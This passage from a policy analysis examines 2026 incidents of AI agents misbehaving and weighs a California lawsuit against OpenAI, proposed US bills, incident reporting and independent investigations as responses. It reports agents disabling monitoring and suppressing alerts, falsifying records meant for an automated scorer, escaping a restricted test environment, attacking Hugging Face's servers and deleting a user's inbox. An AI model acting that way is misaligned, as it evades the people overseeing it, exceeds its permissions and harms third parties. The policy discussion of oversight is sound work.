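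Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. This is more worrying than the falsified records in July, which seemed meant for an automated scorer. It brings the evidence closer to Ajeya Cotra's takeover scenario, in which agents weaken the systems that monitor them. How much closer depends on whether the agents were trying to avoid notice or removed the monitoring because it got in the way of another task.

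OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Other developers' agents have attacked outsiders, but that doesn't rebut the charge of carelessness, which depends on the precautions OpenAI took and its staff's decision to let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June. Pusateri's point is a better argument for industry-wide rules, since a court order would bind only OpenAI.

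The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If both defendants were liable for every violation, 80 incidents would cost $400,000 and 700 attacking agents $3.5 million, both trivial sums for OpenAI. If the court counted one violation for each of a million Californians who received a misleading promise about safety, the penalty would be $5 billion. A large penalty is therefore more likely to come from what OpenAI told the public than from the attack.

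Hugging Face would probably get nothing from the case. The state is asking for restitution of any money or property that OpenAI obtained improperly, and OpenAI took no payment from Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, would have to sue separately to recover the cost of the break-in. The case is at an early stage, and the state's claims are still allegations.

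### Letting third parties sue developers

Some proposals in Congress would help third parties bring claims themselves. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for them to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 7 October 2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

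The SAFE rule would fit the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI developed the models and did not intend the break-in. It would be less useful in the other cases:

- The gym member could perhaps make a claim against Anthropic, whose model Bird's agent used, but a lost place in a class isn't worth a lawsuit.
- Scott Shambaugh would need to know which company's model wrote the article about him, and the operator had switched between several.
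- June Chong's photographs appeared on a dating profile that somebody probably set up on purpose, so the deception was not an unintended action by a model.
- Yue was the agent's owner, not a third party.

The rule would still give people like Shambaugh someone to sue when the operator is anonymous. But it would make the developer pay even when the operator had behaved worse. A law that held only the developer liable would give operators like MJ Rathbun's no reason to be more careful.

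Much also depends on whether a claimant must prove carelessness. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft by Senate negotiators that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. A victim would then usually have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. Hugging Face could use the missed alarms as evidence, but a small claimant would struggle to learn what happened inside the company. Liability for any unintended action would avoid that problem, but would also make careful developers pay for accidents they could not reasonably have prevented.

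Europe has a similar gap. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses renewed calls for liability rules after the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. The debate now includes harm that systems cause during testing, before anyone sells them. The harm at Hugging Face was of this kind, and a law written for products already on the market might not cover it.

### Bills that treat agents as slipping out of control

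Senator Adam Schiff wrote in September that developers were losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and called it "science fiction come to life" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

MONITOR would require developers of advanced AI to get a license before releasing a model. This requirement would not have stopped the agents Schiff was writing about. Nearly all of those that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on one that was already public.

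Approval before release is better suited to problems with products. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Bird's agent, took risky steps without permission, and released it with a warning. A regulator testing the model might have found the same flaw, but requiring a licence would have helped only if the regulator had considered the flaw serious enough to refuse one.

The FRONTIER Act relies more on information. The original version of 23 July, H.R. 9925, would have required independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe Trahan's revised version as setting no binding federal safety standards.

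A duty to report incidents might have done more to prevent the July attack than a licensing requirement. OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack began, that agents had reached the internet without permission. A regulator who knew this could have asked how OpenAI was isolating its tests. This would have required a law that covered incidents that had not yet caused obvious damage.

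The SAFE AI Act goes further than either of the other bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external use. CAISI, the part of NIST that deals with advanced AI, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but they see delay as its biggest problem. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than OpenClaw has existed.

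The SAFE bill combines several descriptions of the risk. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". She treats the models as dangerous and the companies as responsible, which is close to what the evidence supports. The bill's liability rule addresses harm already done, and its limits on growth are meant to prevent much worse harm.

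Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 23 July 2026). It would have changed little in July, because OpenAI could already stop its agents but didn't know until 20 July that they had attacked Hugging Face.

In September, the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. None of the main cases involved the two countries' governments, so the channel would not have helped with them. It could help if a ministry received 200,000 requests in a day, as the US Department of Education did in June, and suspected a rival state. Officials could ask the other government about the requests, though it might not know whose agents sent them either.

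### Where the proposals stand

None of these American bills is law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that eleven AI bills had passed committees over the summer but none had reached the floor of the House. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so sponsors of the December proposals will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

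SAFE is the only one of the three main bills with a Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, is still talking to Trahan but has not formally joined the new version. The original was meant to replace differing state rules with national ones, but none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. That change may have made Republican support harder to win.

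| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Where it might have helped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restrictions on OpenClaw | Introduced in March | Exposed panels and malicious skills in the offices covered | Home installations |
| Advice from cyber agencies | Published, but voluntary | Gym waiting list | Hugging Face |
| California's lawsuit | Filed on 16 November | Preventing a repeat at OpenAI | Agents from other companies |
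| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | No clear case | Hugging Face, because nobody knew to stop the agents |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Faults in released models, if serious enough to refuse a licence | Hugging Face |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed, not passed | Earlier warning about OpenAI's agents | Moltbook's database |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Compensation for Hugging Face | Malicious OpenClaw skills |
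| US-China incident channel | Announced in September | No clear case | Attacks on private companies within one country |

AI companies have drafted laws too. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that the company's draft would apply only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. No 2026 incident involving the agents discussed here is known to have come close to either threshold. Under the draft, a regulator could act on an attack like the one on Hugging Face only by arguing that the same model might do something far worse.

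Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. A high threshold makes sense for emergency powers to shut down a product that millions of people use, but much less sense for a duty to report incidents, which is meant to catch problems while they are still small.

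### Agents inside companies

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, identified the weakness of rules like MONITOR's a week after OpenAI admitted its role. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) wrote that the White House had in effect begun to require safety tests before companies released their most advanced models. She argued that focusing on release dates ignores how heavily companies use those models internally beforehand. She added that no existing policy would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government, about the attack.

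Her simplest remedy is to run the same tests regularly, perhaps every three months, on the best models inside each company. Regulators would then learn sooner what the models can do. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their abilities, and agents have also acted against real people during a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. More tests would give agents more chances to escape unless the rules also covered how testers isolate them.

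Toner's longer-term suggestions deal with this better. Biology laboratories must meet stricter safety standards when they handle more dangerous material, and a similar scale for AI could have required stricter isolation once OpenAI removed its models' usual safeguards. She also describes the examiners who work inside large banks. If staff had told an examiner at OpenAI about the alarm on 27 June, the examiner might have asked why the test was still running.

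Her argument has made some headway. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. According to Hashim and colleagues, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. How much this helps will depend on whether the auditors can see internal experiments or only finished models.

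Even rules on internal deployment may take effect too late. The agents that traded answers on the German wiki were in training, as was the one that reached a public chatbot on 20 September. If "deployment" means using a finished model, such rules would cover neither case. A rule that applied whenever a model could reach outside systems would cover training, testing and internal use without anyone having to distinguish between them.

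### Harms that tests miss

Tests before release can also miss harms that appear only when people use an agent for real tasks. Yue's agent caused trouble only when she moved it from a small test inbox to her main one. A laboratory could have tested the agent on a large inbox, but testers can't anticipate every combination of model, add-on, memory setting and owner. They would also have had little reason to test a dating site for agents before anyone built one.

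Reports from actual use could fill some of this gap. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices. It also gives public bodies a role in checking the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose contributors include Marta Ziosi, notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report supports the approach but warns that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

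The word "serious" leaves out much of what happened to ordinary people in 2026. A deleted inbox or a stolen place in a gym class would be too minor for a state official to investigate. But thousands of similar reports about one model could reveal a fault that no single report would show.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against users' intentions before it proposed in July that developers record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal, under which independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them closely.

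Investigators would first establish what the agents did, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether they deceived people or worked together. They would then look for the cause in the model's training, for example by checking whether a particular training run had rewarded similar behaviour. Finally, they would assess whether the developer's planned fixes were likely to remove that cause.

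A full investigation would require much more access than outsiders usually get. Investigators would run the models themselves, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they could also run ablation tests, in which a developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower inquiry first.

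The inquiry at OpenAI in August fell well short of this. The investigators could say a good deal about how the agents behaved, but the limits OpenAI set meant they could say much less about how training had produced that behaviour.

One reasonable objection to METR's plan concerns its independence. METR is proposing work it would be well placed to do itself, and it depends on good relations with the companies it would investigate. A public body with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to avoid offending those companies, though it would still need to hire people who understand the models.

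Nguyen and colleagues, among other critics of the word "misaligned", were not responding to this proposal, but their complaint applies to part of it. An investigation into agents' motives could miss why managers approved a risky test or why staff ignored an alarm. METR's questions about safeguards and planned fixes partly address this objection. A complete inquiry would also examine the company's decisions, just as air accident investigators check the pilot's working hours as well as the engine.

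Lawsuits create a harder problem, because a company that expects to be sued has good reason to write less down and say less to outsiders. California's complaint, for example, uses what OpenAI told investigators and what it published about its agents disabling monitoring. US law addresses this problem in aviation by barring the use of the accident board's reports in civil suits for damages, while letting victims prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI would protect candour, but it would need to let regulators act on concealment, or companies could use an investigation to protect themselves.

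### Whether the two agendas compete

Governments could try to protect people from today's agents and prevent loss of control at the same time, but a few policy questions do require choosing between the two. The clearest is whether federal law should override state law. The Senate draft that Stan described in September combined a new power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Depending on what those state laws covered, people could have gained protection from a catastrophe but lost protection from everyday harms. The three current House and Senate bills avoid this tradeoff by leaving stronger state laws in place.

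The bills' scope is another source of competition. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act, said the bill focused only on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. That focus makes sense for preventing catastrophes, but a law limited to those companies would not cover the site where OpenClaw users share skills, the dating site that displayed Chong's photographs, or Moltbook. If Congress passes one major AI law and then turns to something else, those gaps could last for years.

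ARI's letter offers some evidence of cooperation. Its signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Common Sense Media, as well as two groups that campaign on catastrophic risk, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. They agreed on binding standards and independent checks for advanced AI. But they still had to set priorities, and they listed safety rules for children's chatbots among the measures that "deserve Congress's attention" rather than in the minimum they demanded.

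A few measures would serve both agendas, including a reliable way to trace an agent to its operator. This would have helped Shambaugh, who could not identify the person behind MJ Rathbun, and Hugging Face, which could not tell whose agents were in its servers. It would work best for careless operators, because someone running a covert operation could omit the identification or copy another company's label. It would also make anonymous use harder for people with good reasons for it, unless only a court or regulator could see the operator's name.

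Limits on access also serve both agendas. Denying an agent permission to delete emails keeps it from emptying an inbox, and blocking internet access during training keeps an agent from attacking a government website. The agendas diverge as agents become more capable. A simple permission setting is enough for an inbox assistant that makes mistakes, but OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and escaped their restricted environment. People worried about loss of control therefore want further measures, such as SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities. Those limits would do little to help a gym member who loses a place in a class.

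Incident reporting probably offers the most common ground, provided the threshold is low enough to include small harms. That would bring in many reports, since the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found hundreds of mostly minor incidents in a month by searching X alone. An official who had to read every report of a deleted inbox might miss the one about agents leaving each other messages on a company's servers. *Trust but Verify* lists the sorting of incident reports among the first decisions California has to make. Staff could immediately review any report involving unauthorised access or tampering with monitoring, and count the rest by model and type of failure.
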